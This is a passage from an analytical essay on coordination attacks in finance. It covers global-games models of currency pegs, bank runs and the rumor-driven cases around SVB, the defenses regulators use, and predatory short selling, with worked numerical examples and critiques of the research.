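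These results depend on the first move being a real attack that costs money if it fails, so they do not show that a trader could get the same effect by announcing a fake position. Corsetti and colleagues also leave out reasons for keeping quiet. A trader still building a position wants to sell before the price moves, and a fund with large investments in the country may prefer the peg to survive.

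In practice, large players have often moved late. *'Large' versus 'small' players* (Bjønnes, Holden and colleagues, 2014) used weekly records of who traded the Norwegian and Swedish currencies. Foreign traders, the large players in the study, moved last in three episodes of pressure on the Norwegian krone, in 1992, 1997 and 1998, but early in Sweden in 1998. The paper attributes this to the extra interest that traders pay if they bet against a currency before its peg breaks. A large trader who can react quickly may prefer to let others pay it. In Sweden, the interest gap did not widen during the attack, so large traders had little to gain from waiting.

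The records do not identify individual traders, so Bjønnes and colleagues used foreigners as a stand-in for large players. This is reasonable, since foreign customers of Swedish banks made trades more than three times as large on average, but it is inexact. Four episodes are also very few, though they are enough to show that leading the attack is not always the most profitable choice for a large player. *The Role of Large Players in a Dynamic Currency Attack Game* (Li and Milne, 2007) is compatible with this, since the large player in its model can either speed up or delay the collapse.

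### Why public statements have so much influence

A visible attack is a public signal, so each trader learns something about the peg and also knows what everyone else has just learned. The second piece of knowledge can have a much larger effect than the first.

Angeletos and Werning's *Crises and Prices* gives the equation for a version of the game in which traders see both a private reading and a public one. Suppose the private readings have a typical error of 0.02 and the public one 0.1, with t still at 0.4. The public reading should hardly matter to a trader whose private reading is 0.60, because if it falls from 0.7 to 0.5, the trader's best estimate of θ falls only from 0.604 to 0.596.

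Solving the equation shows that the threshold rises from 0.28 to 0.81. A peg with a true strength of 0.6 survives after the first public reading and falls after the second. Traders barely change their estimates of the peg's strength, but they change their expectations about each other, because each trader knows that the others have seen the bad number and that the others know this too.

If public information is precise enough, both outcomes become possible again. Angeletos and Werning show that a single outcome is guaranteed only if the typical private error is below about 2.5 times the square of the typical public error. For example, when the public error is 0.1, the private error must be below 0.025.

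They then argue that this condition is likely to fail in a real crisis, a serious objection to Morris and Shin's result. Traders watch prices, and prices reflect what other traders privately know. As private information improves, so does the public information in the price. In their main model, sufficiently precise private information therefore leads to multiple possible outcomes, the opposite of what Morris and Shin found. The same happens if people watch each other's actions directly, as in a riot or a bank run. For example, in the months before Argentina's crisis of 2001–2002, the news media reported widely on the steady fall in bank deposits.

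The formula θ* = 1 − t shows how costs and beliefs affect the threshold when people have little public information to coordinate on. When they have a lot, the outcome may depend on which expectation happens to take hold. We should therefore not treat θ* as a number that an attacker or a central bank could look up.

A signal may not need to contain information to help people coordinate. In an experiment by Fehr, Heinemann and a colleague, people saw random signals unrelated to the payoffs. People still used the signals to coordinate when they were public and conspicuous.

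An attacker can therefore gain more from one prominent public statement than from saying the same thing in many private conversations. Authorities can defend a peg with public statements for the same reason, and Morris and Shin recommend prominent announcements, ideally like a town hall meeting, where everyone can see that everyone else is listening. They argue that the Clinton administration's $40 billion rescue package for Mexico worked more because it was so public than because of its size, but they don't test this.

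Publishing a reading can also backfire. In the example above, the threshold without a public reading is 0.60, so publishing a reading of 0.5 makes an attack more likely than silence would. An authority might try to publish only good news, but traders would presumably learn to treat its silence as bad news. However, Bjønnes and colleagues cite a model in which large players matter more when public signals are weak, so an authority that keeps quiet may leave the crowd to follow the largest trader.

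### What people do in the laboratory

Heinemann and colleagues tested the game on 345 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona, in groups of 15. Each student chose repeatedly between a safe payment of 20 or 50 points and a risky option that represented attacking a currency peg. The risky option paid Y points if enough of the group chose it and nothing otherwise. Y varied at random from 10 to 90, and a higher Y meant a weaker peg. In most sessions, an attack needed ten people to succeed at Y = 40 and five at Y = 60. Everyone saw the exact value of Y in 13 sessions. In the other 12, each student saw a separate estimate that could be off by up to 10.

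These are the average values of Y above which attacks succeeded in the sessions with those numbers, leaving out students who had played before:

| Safe payment | Everyone sees Y | Private errors | Prediction for private errors | Lowest Y at which attacking could pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40.5 | 44.2 | 41.8 | 20 |
| 50 | 52.8 | 54.7 | 66.0 | 50 |

The prediction was good when the safe payment was 20, but when it was 50, the students attacked far more readily than predicted. Still, as predicted, they attacked less when the safe payment was higher or when success needed more people. Their choices with public information fitted the rule of acting as if each other person would attack with a probability of about two thirds, which is much simpler than 30 layers of reasoning. But the researchers chose the two-thirds figure after seeing the results.

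Public information did not make attacks erratic, even though the theory allows two outcomes over a wide range of Y. In 24 of 26 runs with public information, a threshold value of Y cleanly separated failed attacks from successful ones. This happened in 9 of 24 runs with private errors. *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2004), the published version of the study, concludes that the thresholds were about equally predictable in both conditions.

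Public information made attacks slightly more common. It lowered the threshold by about 2.5 points, which made a successful attack about 3 percentage points more likely. With the same payoffs and full public information, some groups settled on a threshold near 33 and others near 48, so an attacker who knew the payoffs exactly would still have had to guess how a new group would behave. The experiment did not include market prices, so it does not test Angeletos and Werning's objection about them.

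In *Experimental Analysis on the Role of A Large Speculator in Currency Crises*, Arikawa, Suzuki-Löffelholz and Taketa (2005) had 70 participants in Tokyo play both in groups of ten equal players and in groups where one player controlled six of the ten units. The small players attacked more readily when a large one was present. In the fitted model, a small player with a private signal of 55, on a scale where higher numbers meant a weaker currency, attacked 38 percent of the time without a large player and 65 percent with one.

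This supports the main prediction of Corsetti and colleagues, but with a player far larger than the 10 percent in the example. The groups with a large player also had only five members, and smaller groups may find it easier to coordinate. Arikawa and colleagues describe another experiment, by Cheung and Friedman, in which a large player made successful attacks more likely, but making that player larger did not significantly strengthen the effect.

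*Experimental analysis on the role of a large speculator in currency crises* (Taketa, Suzuki-Löffelholz and Arikawa, 2009) reports that a large player's arrival raised the chance of a successful attack by more than the same player's departure lowered it. If this also holds in markets, limiting position sizes after traders have become used to a large player may calm the market less than a regulator expects. The earlier paper suggests a more ordinary explanation for the difference, which is that people took more risks in the second half because they had already won some money. Everyone chose at the same time in the 2005 design, so it did not test what happens when the large player visibly moves first, which has the largest effect in the theory.

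## Bank runs and attempts to start them

Depositors are in much the same position as the small traders in a currency attack, because each withdrawal gives the remaining depositors more reason to withdraw. Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published the standard model of bank runs in 1983, before global games were developed. In their model, a run can destroy a bank even if its loans are good.

### How a run can break a sound bank

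People don't know when they will need their savings, but long investments usually pay more than short ones. A bank deals with this by pooling many people's money. It promises to repay anyone on demand and invests most of the money for years, expecting only a few people to ask for repayment at once.

Suppose a bank owes each depositor 1 on demand and has put all the money into loans. The loans pay 1.5 at maturity but only 0.8 if the bank has to sell them early. Depositors who wait share whatever is left at maturity. If a share w of the depositors withdraw early, the bank has to sell w/0.8 of its loans to pay them, so each depositor who waits gets

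1.5 × (1 − w/0.8) / (1 − w)

Once more than about 57 percent of depositors withdraw, those who wait receive less than 1 each and would do better to withdraw too. If the loans fetch only 0.6 in an early sale, the threshold falls to 33 percent.

| Share who withdraw early | Payment for waiting if loans sell at 0.8 | Payment for waiting if loans sell at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 20% | 1.41 | 1.25 |
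| 33% | 1.31 | 1.00 |
| 40% | 1.25 | 0.83 |
| 57% | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| 80% | 0 | 0 |

For any payment at maturity R and early sale price L, the threshold is L(R − 1)/(R − L). The 1983 paper instead assumes that an early sale returns exactly what the bank invested, and that the bank has promised a little more than that. In both cases, the bank is fragile because it owes more on demand than it could raise by selling its assets early.

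The model has two stable outcomes. Suppose 20 percent of depositors need their money early for ordinary reasons. If the rest expect each other to wait, they wait, and each gets 1.41. If they expect a run, they all go to withdraw, because the bank can pay only 80 out of every 100 depositors in full and those near the front of the queue are paid first.

To start a run, an attacker must recruit another 37 percent of depositors when the loans sell at 0.8, but only another 13 percent when they sell at 0.6. This fall in the market price cuts the number of extra depositors needed by about two thirds, even if every borrower will still repay in full.

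An attacker doesn't have to convince anybody that the bank is bad, or even that a run is likely. Suppose a depositor thinks that either the usual 20 percent will withdraw or everybody will. Waiting earns an extra 0.41 in the first case, while withdrawing gives an 80 percent chance of getting 1 instead of nothing in the second. A depositor who cares only about the average result should withdraw if the chance of a run is above about 34 percent. Real depositors gain far less by staying, perhaps some interest and the convenience of not moving. If staying is worth only 0.02, the threshold falls to about 2.4 percent, so it can be reasonable to withdraw over a rumor that is probably false.

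None of this applies if the loans are bad. If they will pay only 0.9 at maturity, a depositor does better by withdrawing even if everyone else stays, so there is no good outcome that a rumor could disrupt. Real runs often combine bad finances with fear of what other depositors will do. *Risky Tweets in Quiet Times* (Gam, Liu and Xu, 2026) cites a study that attributed two thirds of withdrawals from a large Greek bank to the bank's worsening finances and the rest to changed expectations about other depositors' behavior.

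### Rumors in Latvia, Bulgaria and Britain

In December 2011, a rumor spread on Twitter and elsewhere in Latvia that Swedbank, the country's largest bank, was in serious trouble in Sweden and Estonia. People queued at cash machines on a Sunday and withdrew a sum in the low tens of millions of euros, which was small for a bank of that size. Swedbank denied the rumor and kept refilling the machines, and the queues soon disappeared. Police opened an investigation, but little evidence of intent became public at the time. Three weeks earlier, regulators had shut another Latvian bank, Krājbanka, after finding that a large amount of its money was missing, so people who passed on the Swedbank rumor may well have believed it.

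A more serious run began in Bulgaria in June 2014 at Corporate Commercial Bank, the country's fourth largest, after a public feud between its main owner and a powerful politician who also owned media outlets. The central bank took control of it on June 20. Text messages, emails and social media posts then warned people that their money was not safe at First Investment Bank, the third largest. On Friday, June 27, its customers withdrew about 800 million leva (roughly €410 million), around a tenth of its deposits, and the bank closed its branches early. By the time they reopened on Monday, the European Commission had approved a state credit line of 3.3 billion leva for Bulgarian banks, and the run stopped.

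A deliberate attempt to start a run is more plausible in Bulgaria than in Latvia. The central bank described an organized attack on the banking system, and police arrested several people on suspicion of spreading the messages. But arrests don't prove guilt, and officials had a reason to blame outsiders for a crisis that began under their supervision. Depositors at Corporate Commercial Bank were right to worry, whoever helped to start the run there. Auditors later found losses so large that the central bank withdrew the bank's license.

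In May 2019, messages in West London WhatsApp groups warned that Metro Bank, a British lender, might be about to close and urged customers to empty their accounts and safe deposit boxes. Customers queued at some branches that weekend. Metro Bank publicly denied the rumor, kept allowing withdrawals, and raised £375 million from investors within the week.

Metro Bank's deposits fell by about £2 billion in the first half of 2019, but we cannot tell how much of this the WhatsApp messages caused, because the bank was already losing customers. In January, it had admitted understating the riskiness of some of its loans, and its share price had collapsed. Nobody publicly identified a person who wrote the messages to harm the bank, and a worried customer could have written them.

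In all three cases, something true, such as a recent bank failure or an accounting mistake, made the rumor more believable. We would expect this if depositors will withdraw their money at even a small chance of a run. It also means that we can infer little about an author's intent from the fact that a message was false.

### Silicon Valley Bank and the dispute over Twitter

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology startups and the venture capital firms that fund them. It had invested much of their deposits in long-term government bonds and mortgage securities, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. In the model's terms, the early sale price had dropped. On March 8, 2023, the bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds and needed new capital.

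Customers withdrew about $42 billion from SVB the next day, according to FM magazine's *Social media-driven bank runs burden regulators with a bigger problem* (2023). A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) gives a figure of $40 billion and says the bank expected requests for another $100 billion the day after. Together, these withdrawals would have removed about four fifths of the bank's deposits. Regulators closed the bank on the morning of March 10. The Financial Times' *Wake up to the dangers of digital bank runs* (2023) notes that international liquidity rules prepared banks to lose a quarter of their deposits over 30 days, and SVB lost that much within hours.

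SVB's depositors were unusually easy to frighten. US deposit insurance covers $250,000 per customer at each bank, and 94 percent of SVB's deposits were uninsured. Many of the depositors also knew each other or had the same investors. A few venture capital firms could act as large players without having much money in the bank themselves, because dozens of startups would follow their advice.

FM magazine mentions reports that Founders Fund, Peter Thiel's investment firm, was telling companies to withdraw their cash from Silicon Valley Bank (SVB). This is weak evidence of an attack, because a firm that wanted to protect its startups would have done the same, and Thiel later said he still had $50 million of his own money in SVB when it failed. The advice may have helped push the bank past its tipping point, but nobody has shown that this was the purpose.

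#### The evidence that Twitter matters

Many observers called this the first bank run caused by social media. J. Anthony Cookson and other finance professors made the first systematic attempt to test the idea (Fortune, 2023). They collected 5.4 million tweets about listed US banks from January 2020 to March 2023 and compared the banks' losses during the crisis. Banks in the top third for Twitter activity before the run lost about 6.7 percentage points more of their stock market value than other banks. The difference was larger among banks with weak balance sheets. Banks with more Twitter activity also lost more uninsured deposits in the first quarter of 2023.

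Because the professors measured Twitter activity before the run, the run cannot have caused it. But banks that people discuss a lot on Twitter may differ in other ways, such as having customers who follow financial news closely. The stock price results also reflect the behavior of investors rather than depositors. The deposit results reflect depositors' behavior more directly, but they cover a full quarter, so they cannot show what happened within a few days in March.

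Gam and colleagues, in a paper from a University of St Andrews series, studied calmer times, using data on US banks from 2009 to 2022. They sorted the banks into three groups by the number of tweets that mentioned their parent company's stock and measured how strongly deposits responded to falling profits. Non-core deposits are mostly those that customers or brokers move readily. Their response was 41 percent stronger in the middle group, and 74 percent stronger in the top group, than in the bottom group. If a given fall in profits led a bank in the bottom group to lose $100 million of these deposits, a similar bank in the top group would lose $174 million. Core deposits, such as ordinary checking accounts, showed no such effect.

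Gam and colleagues found that Twitter's effect on withdrawals persisted even at banks that already published clear information, where tweets should add little news. This suggests that depositors weren't leaving only because they learned about bad results sooner. The effect was stronger at banks that had fewer assets they could sell quickly, and where users shared and liked the tweets more. This pattern fits depositors worrying about what other depositors have seen, which is also how a public signal moved small traders in the currency game.

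Twitter attention isn't random, so the researchers also studied a change that banks didn't choose, Twitter's doubling of its length limit for posts to 280 characters in November 2017. Banks that had received little attention before the change received more tweets after it, and their non-core deposits became more sensitive to profits. This makes a causal effect more likely, although other things may have changed for small banks at the same time. Tweets that mention stock symbols come largely from investors, so they are an imperfect measure of what depositors read.

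#### The Federal Reserve's second look

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had already conducted an internal review of its supervision of SVB in 2023. The review, led by Michael Barr, suggested that social media and a closely connected group of depositors might have permanently changed the speed of bank runs. Michelle Bowman, who succeeded Barr as head of supervision, commissioned a new review from an outside firm, Starling. According to the Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures*, the first review was quick and limited in scope, and the second was meant to find out why supervisors had not acted in time.

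Bowman (2026) announced the first results on September 18, 2026, in *Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on initial findings*. The journalist Liezel Once (2026) gives the fullest account in *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act*. Starling had hired another consultancy, Charles River Associates, to analyze social media, and it found no evidence that posts had triggered the run on SVB or sped it up. About 96 percent of the related activity came after the bank's failure had become inevitable.

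That percentage would be high whether or not the early posts mattered, because most posts about any disaster come after it happens. If there had been 100,000 posts about SVB, the remaining 4 percent would be 4,000 posts, and a handful read by the right investors might have been enough to start the run. The percentage also depends on when analysts decide failure became inevitable. If they choose the point when most depositors had decided to leave, they have to explain what led those depositors to that decision.

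The consultants may still be right about public posts. Venture capitalists reportedly warned each other through private messages and email chains, and depositors also used group texts, Slack, WhatsApp and phone calls. Fortune (2023) noted that there are no public data on these conversations. If these conversations started the run, Twitter was mostly where outsiders watched it. The bank would still have failed in a digital run, since people used phones and computers both to spread the warnings and to withdraw their money.

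The findings conflict less than the headlines suggest, because the studies asked different questions. Cookson's team compared many banks and found that those with more Twitter attention suffered more in the crisis. Charles River Associates examined what started and sped up the run at SVB alone. Twitter could have had little effect on SVB but helped spread fear to other banks. The evidence that it spread fear is better, because it rests on a comparison between banks. Twitter's role at SVB is still disputed, and Esposito (2026), in *The Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, holds that social media and digital banking helped accelerate the run.

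Critics also question the review's independence. Senator Elizabeth Warren called it an attempt to rewrite history to justify deregulation, and a June letter from the Senate Banking Committee alleged that Starling had a significant conflict of interest. Analysts quoted in *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure* (Campbell, 2026) had similar doubts, while Starling said it was concerned with facts rather than politics. The Fed did not release the full report in September, so outsiders could not check how Charles River Associates had chosen the posts or the moment of no return. *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026) describes that first stage as mainly an assessment of three earlier government reviews.

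Starling published a second report on November 30. It draws on interviews with current and former Fed officials and describes in detail how SVB failed, according to 中财网's *美联储报告揭SVB利率风险监管失职根源* (2026), a Chinese news brief. Supervisors had done a lot of work on SVB without fixing its exposure to interest rates. Starling plans four reports in all, the last due in early 2027.

### What people say they would do

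If false rumors can start bank runs, cheap AI-written rumors might start more. In 2025, the British research company Say No to Disinfo and the communications firm Fenimore Harper showed UK bank customers examples of AI-generated content suggesting that their money was not safe. A third said they were "extremely likely" to move their money, and another 27 percent said "somewhat likely", the Cyprus Mail reported.

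The study also estimated that every £10 spent on advertising such content could move up to £1 million of deposits. This estimate combines the price of advertisements, the number of people likely to see them and the average amount that UK customers hold. If a thousand views cost £5, £10 buys 2,000 views, and each view would have to move £500 on average, including views by people who scroll past without reading. The estimate also counts a survey answer as an actual transfer of money. The £1 million figure is better read as what could happen if nearly everything went right for the attacker.

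Survey participants may also say they would move their money for reasons unrelated to the rumor, perhaps because the question itself worries them. A survey that randomly assigns participants to different messages can separate a message's effect from these other reasons. The *Online Appendix for “Bank Run, Interrupted”*, which accompanies a paper in *Management Science*, describes such a survey of 1,200 people in the United States in March 2025. All participants imagined that there was a run on another bank in their state, that a popular Twitter user was telling everyone to withdraw, and that some of their own deposits were uninsured. Each then saw one of eight versions of what happened next.

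In one version, a friend said they had taken their money out of the participant's bank. In others, the bank sent an email saying it was financially strong, or a contact there sent an informal text saying all was well. Some participants saw a headline in which the president or the head of the Fed vouched for the banks, and some saw a Fed article about the damage done by runs in the Great Depression. Of the last two groups, one saw nothing more and the other saw a headline about the weather. Comparing the other groups with these two shows how much a friend's withdrawal or a bank's reassurance changes people's answers. The comparison cannot measure the effect of the rumor itself, because all eight groups saw it.

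The participants' explanations fit the theory fairly well. One participant who would withdraw wrote that "rumors become reality when enough people panic", which is close to a summary of Diamond and Dybvig. Another took a tweet and a news article together as proof that something was wrong, although none of the news headlines in the survey said so. A reassuring headline may therefore frighten some people who would otherwise have ignored the rumor. A participant who would not withdraw thought the government would pay "even if it's uninsured". That is a reasonable guess after the rescue of SVB's depositors, and it suggests that past rescues can calm depositors without insurance.

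The survey has about 150 people in each group, so a difference of less than roughly 11 percentage points between two groups could easily be due to chance. It also asks people to imagine one message followed by one reply, whereas in a real run they would see many messages and might watch their friends react. The researchers used the answers to calibrate a simulation with AI-generated depositors, but this cannot correct for people who say one thing and do another.

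Records of real withdrawals support at least the idea that friends influence whether depositors run. Rajkamal Iyer and Manju Puri studied a 2001 run on an Indian bank that began after another bank failed because of fraud. Depositors were more likely to run if others in their social network had done so, and less likely if they had a long relationship with the bank or a loan from it. This is better evidence about the influence of friends than answers to hypothetical questions, though it comes from one bank before mobile banking. I would rely on the surveys to show which messages are worth testing further, but not to predict how much money depositors would withdraw.

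### How well the defenses have worked

Deposit insurance removes the reason to run, because a depositor in the example who is certain to get 1 back whatever the others do gains nothing by being first in the queue. In the model, the insurer never has to pay, because the guarantee prevents the run. About 9,000 US banks failed between 1930 and 1933, but only nine insured banks failed in 1934, the first year of federal deposit insurance. Some of that improvement came from other reforms and from the earlier closure of many weak banks.

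Deposit insurance works less well when it is partial. In 2007, British insurance fully covered only the first £2,000 of a deposit and 90 percent of the next £33,000. Customers of the mortgage lender Northern Rock queued for days to withdraw their money, until the government promised to protect all their deposits. At Silicon Valley Bank, 94 percent of deposits were uninsured. Raising the limit would help, but it would also give large depositors less reason to avoid risky banks.

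Emergency guarantees extend insurance after a run has begun. One ended the queues at Northern Rock, and another protected every deposit at SVB two days after it closed. US regulators gave depositors at Signature Bank the same protection but made no formal promise to those at other banks. First Republic Bank lost about $100 billion of deposits in the quarter SVB failed, and it failed on May 1. A guarantee can also be too broad. Ireland guaranteed nearly all the debts of its main banks in 2008, which slowed the outflow but left taxpayers responsible for enormous losses.

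A lender of last resort, usually the central bank, lets a bank pay depositors without selling its loans at a bad price. Suppose 60 percent of depositors in the example withdraw, and the bank borrows the 0.6 it needs at 10 percent interest. At maturity it collects 1.5 and repays 0.66, which leaves 0.84 for the remaining 40 percent, or 2.10 each. Waiting now pays more than withdrawing, so depositors have no reason to keep withdrawing. The loan would not help if the bank's assets were bad, because the remaining depositors would share the losses with a large new creditor.

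A bank also has to be able to borrow quickly. 金融界's *美国第二大银行倒闭案真相再反转* (2026), a Chinese account of the Starling review, mentions that SVB was not operationally ready to use the Fed's emergency lending. The run on Northern Rock began when the BBC reported that the bank had asked the Bank of England for help, so news of the defense was the public signal that set off the panic. In Bulgaria, by contrast, the state offered support to the whole banking system, so asking for it did not single out one bank as weak.

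#### Suspending withdrawals

Diamond and Dybvig showed that a bank can also prevent a run by promising to stop paying after a certain point. If everyone knows that exactly 20 percent of depositors need their money early, the bank can close its counters once it has paid 20 percent. The others are then sure of 1.41 and have no reason to hurry. But if 30 percent need their money early, a third of them can't get it. Diamond and Dybvig preferred deposit insurance for this reason.

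Correia, Luck and Verner found that temporarily suspending withdrawals helped many strong American banks survive runs in the 19th and early 20th centuries. Suspension is much harder on depositors if the bank turns out to be insolvent. Customers of Corporate Commercial Bank in Bulgaria had to wait more than five months, until December 2014, for even their insured money. Greece closed its banks for three weeks in 2015 and limited cash withdrawals to €60 a day. This kept the banks from running out of money, but it did serious harm to people and businesses that had done nothing to cause the run.

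People may also withdraw early if they expect a suspension. US money market funds are the clearest example. These funds hold short-term debt and let investors withdraw daily, so they face much the same risk as banks. After a run on them in 2008, regulators allowed certain funds to charge a withdrawal fee or block withdrawals for up to ten business days (a "gate"). A fund could do so once the assets it could turn into cash within a week fell below 30 percent of its total assets.

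Under the rule, an investor who might need cash next week had a good reason to leave a fund at 33 percent today, and each withdrawal brought the fund closer to 30. In March 2020, large investors withdrew nearly a third of the money in publicly offered institutional prime funds within two weeks. Researchers later found that outflows sped up more at funds nearer the limit. Some managers avoided using their most liquid assets, which were meant for emergencies, because using them would have brought their funds closer to the limit. No fund closed its gate, but the possibility was enough to drive withdrawals, which eased only after the Fed offered emergency support.

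In 2023, regulators removed the gates and the link between fees and the 30 percent limit. Institutional prime funds now generally have to charge a fee when investors withdraw more than 5 percent of the fund in a day, unless the cost of those withdrawals is negligible. The example shows why a fee can work better. If the bank's loans sell at 0.8 and a depositor who leaves early gets only 0.8, those who stay still receive 1.5 each, so the strategic complementarity disappears. A bank could hardly charge such a fee on ordinary accounts, since customers expect a dollar in the bank to be worth a dollar.

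#### Rebuttals and monitoring

Swedbank and Metro Bank both quickly denied the rumors about them and survived, but they also kept paying everyone who asked, so we can't separate the effect of the denials from the effect of the payments. The same is true of First Investment Bank in Bulgaria, which survived after appeals for calm came together with a large credit line. Depositors have good reason to discount a denial, because a failing bank would also deny that it was failing, but would find it harder to keep its cash machines full.

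Banks can respond faster if they notice a rumor early. Say No to Disinfo recommends that banks link their monitoring of news and social media to their monitoring of withdrawals, so they can tell whether a false story is changing what customers do. That seems sensible, because most alarming posts presumably have no effect on deposits. The fintech company Revolut says it already watches for threats in real time. The European Central Bank has asked some banks to monitor social media, and a US bank regulator hired a firm called Inca to do so across several platforms. Fortune (2024) reported that Inca's system had not triggered any alerts by May 2024. There had been no run like SVB's since the contract began, so the lack of alerts is weak evidence about whether the system would work.

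An early warning is useful only if somebody acts on it. Bowman said that Fed staff knew or should have known about SVB's weaknesses by March 2022, a year before the run. That would have been enough time for SVB to reduce its interest rate risk and prepare to borrow from the Fed, whereas it had about a day once the run began. According to Starling, examiners thought it was safer for their careers to do nothing than to risk a wrong decision, and it was unclear who had the authority to decide. The Fed now requires its examination teams to report monthly on any matter where they were unsure whether to intervene.

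## Short attacks on currencies and companies

A short seller profits when a price falls, unlike a depositor who joins a run to avoid a loss. The short seller borrows a share, sells it for $100, and hopes to buy it back for $70, return it to the lender and keep $30 minus fees. If the price rises to $150 instead, the short seller loses $50, and the potential loss is unlimited because the price can keep rising. The attackers in the currency game make the same bet with borrowed currency. Traders can also bet against a currency by agreeing to sell it later at a price fixed today.

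In a short attack, a trader bets that a price will fall and also helps to cause the fall. Most short selling is not an attack. Many short sellers simply think a price is too high, or use a short position to insure against losses elsewhere. A trader who pushes a price from $100 to $90 by selling shares will tend to push it back to $100 by buying them back, and will make nothing. An attacker therefore needs the price to keep falling for some other reason, usually that somebody else has to sell.

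### How a fall forces more selling

Suppose a fund buys $100 million of shares with $20 million of its own money and $80 million it has borrowed. Its lender requires the fund's own money to make up at least 20 percent of the position. If the shares fall 5 percent, the position is worth $95 million and the fund's own money has shrunk to $15 million, or about 16 percent. The lender then makes a margin call, a demand for more cash. If the fund has none to spare, it must sell $20 million of shares to get back to 20 percent.

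These sales also lower the price, which triggers further margin calls. If every $10 million of sales lowers the price by 1 percent, the calls soon fade and the fund sells about $28 million in all. In a thinner market, where every $10 million lowers the price by 3 percent, it sells about $58 million. If the lender becomes nervous and raises the requirement to 25 percent after the initial fall, the fund has to sell $35 million at once instead of $20 million.

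### Trading against someone who has to sell

Brunnermeier and Pedersen (2005), in *Predatory Trading*, asked what other traders do when they know that a large trader must sell. In their model, a few large traders hold an asset with an expected final value of μ, and each can hold only a limited amount. Long-term investors hold the rest. They buy more only if the price drops, and they don't try to profit from short-term swings. If the total supply is S and the large traders hold X, the price is

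p = μ − λ(S − X)

where λ is how far the price falls for each share that the large traders sell. Selling above a certain speed is very expensive, so nobody can get out in an instant.

In their example, μ = 140, S = 40 and λ = 1. Two large traders hold 8 shares each, which gives a price of 116. One gets into trouble and has to sell all 8. The other wants to end up with 10 shares, the most it can hold, but first sells its own 8 alongside the trader in trouble. The price falls to 100, then recovers to 110 when the predator buys 10 shares.

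The predator sold 8 shares at an average of 108 and bought 8 back at an average of 104, for a profit of 32. The trader in trouble would have received 112 per share by selling alone but got 108, so it lost the same 32.

The profit disappears if nobody has to sell, because the predator's own trades would then push the price down to 108 and back up to 116. It also disappears if healthy traders have plenty of unused capacity, since they would compete to buy the cheap shares immediately. More predators also reduce the overshoot, because each tries to buy back before the others.

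Predators can sometimes create the forced sale themselves. Brunnermeier and Pedersen also consider traders who must liquidate once their wealth drops to a minimum. Others can push a trader who is just above the minimum below it by selling, and that trader's sales can force the next to liquidate. Each trader needs more wealth to survive when people expect more failures, so one trader's loss may lead to one failure or several, depending on expectations. A trader with large reserves survives in every case.

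The real examples are mostly anecdotal. Brunnermeier and Pedersen cite a press allegation that Goldman Sachs and others sold the same assets as Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a heavily indebted hedge fund, as the fund neared failure in 1998. MFA's *Hedge Funds and Financial Stability* (2025) describes LTCM as an isolated example. MFA represents hedge funds and has an interest in that conclusion, but it accepts that forced sales do the most damage when the market has few buyers.

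### When selling changes what a company is worth

In that model, the attack moves the price but does not change the asset's final value. Goldstein and Guembel (2008), in *Manipulation and the Allocational Role of Prices*, describe how selling can reduce the value of the company itself, because its managers use the share price as a source of information.

Suppose a company has a project that will be worth either $30 million or −$20 million, with equal odds. The average is $5 million, so without further information the manager would go ahead. A speculator may know which value is correct, and can trade in two rounds alongside people who buy and sell at random. A dealer sets the price after seeing only the total orders. If the orders suggest that the speculator is selling, the manager may reasonably infer that the project is bad and cancel it. In this example, that inference is right if the speculator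 has more than a one-in-three chance of knowing the project's value.

A speculator who knows nothing can exploit this by selling in both rounds. Two times out of three, the dealer can tell from the first round that the speculator has no good news, so the price collapses at once and the speculator makes nothing. One time in three, a random buyer hides the first sale, and the speculator gets a good price for it. The second sale then usually leads the manager to cancel the project, which makes the shares worth less than the speculator sold them for. On average, the strategy destroys two ninths of the project's expected value.

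If managers ignored the share price, a speculator with no information would never sell in the first round. The speculator can't profit by buying instead, because a buyer who tricks the manager into a bad investment then owns shares in the company that made it. Selling to mislead the manager also works only when the investment decision is close. If the bad outcome were a loss of only $2 million, the manager would cancel only if the chance of an informed speculator were above 93 percent. Campello, Matta and Saffi get a similar result when outside investors watch the price and refuse to finance good projects.

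The same feedback can discourage honest short sellers. Edmans, Goldstein and Jiang point out in *Feedback Effects and the Limits to Arbitrage* (2012) that if an investor sells because a project really is bad, the manager may cancel it, which saves the company money and reduces the investor's profit. Bad news may therefore reach prices more slowly than good news, even without a rule against short selling.

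### Banks whose lenders watch the share price

Banks are more exposed to short attacks than most companies because their lenders can withdraw their money quickly. In *Predatory Short Selling*, Brunnermeier and Oehmke model a bank whose lenders start to withdraw when its debt exceeds a set fraction of its debt plus the market value of its shares.

In their example, the bank's loans will pay 100 at maturity and it owes 68, so its shares are worth 32 and debt makes up 68 percent of the total. Its lenders allow at most 70 percent. A 9 percent fall in the share price, to about 29.1, raises debt to that limit, and any further fall forces the bank to sell loans to repay lenders. Sold in a hurry, the loans fetch only 60 percent of their value, so each sale leaves less for shareholders and pushes the bank back to the limit. If the bank sells everything, it raises 60 and still owes 68, so the shares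 are worthless and the short sellers' low price turns out to be correct.

What happens depends on how much the loans would pay if the bank could hold them:

| Value of loans at maturity | Debt as a share of that value | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Above 113.3 | Below 60% | The bank survives any attack |
| 97.1 to 113.3 | 60% to 70% | It survives if left alone but fails if enough people attack |
| Below 97.1 | Above 70% | It fails |

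A bank in the middle row is vulnerable to short sellers. A bank in the bottom row has broken its limit before anyone attacks, so short sellers may cause its final collapse but did not cause its original problem. If the loans in the example fetched 75 percent in a hurried sale, the bank could repay everyone and short sellers would lose money by attacking it.

A large short seller widens the range of loan values at which the bank is certain to fail, much as a large player raises the threshold in the currency game. A large investor who buys shares to support the bank can narrow that range. The model assumes that the bank can't raise new capital during the attack and that lenders react to its share price. Insured depositors have little reason to react to it, and lenders who know the bank's loans well might not react either. The share price of a company with long-term debt could halve without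 forcing the company to sell any assets.

### The pound in 1992

Britain joined the European Exchange Rate Mechanism (ERM) in 1990. Members promised to keep their currencies within narrow bands against each other, which in practice meant keeping up with the German mark. By the summer of 1992, the pound was overvalued and Britain was in recession. The government could support the pound by raising interest rates, but that would hurt people with mortgages, whom it had promised to protect. Traders could see that the government was close to the highest rates it would accept.

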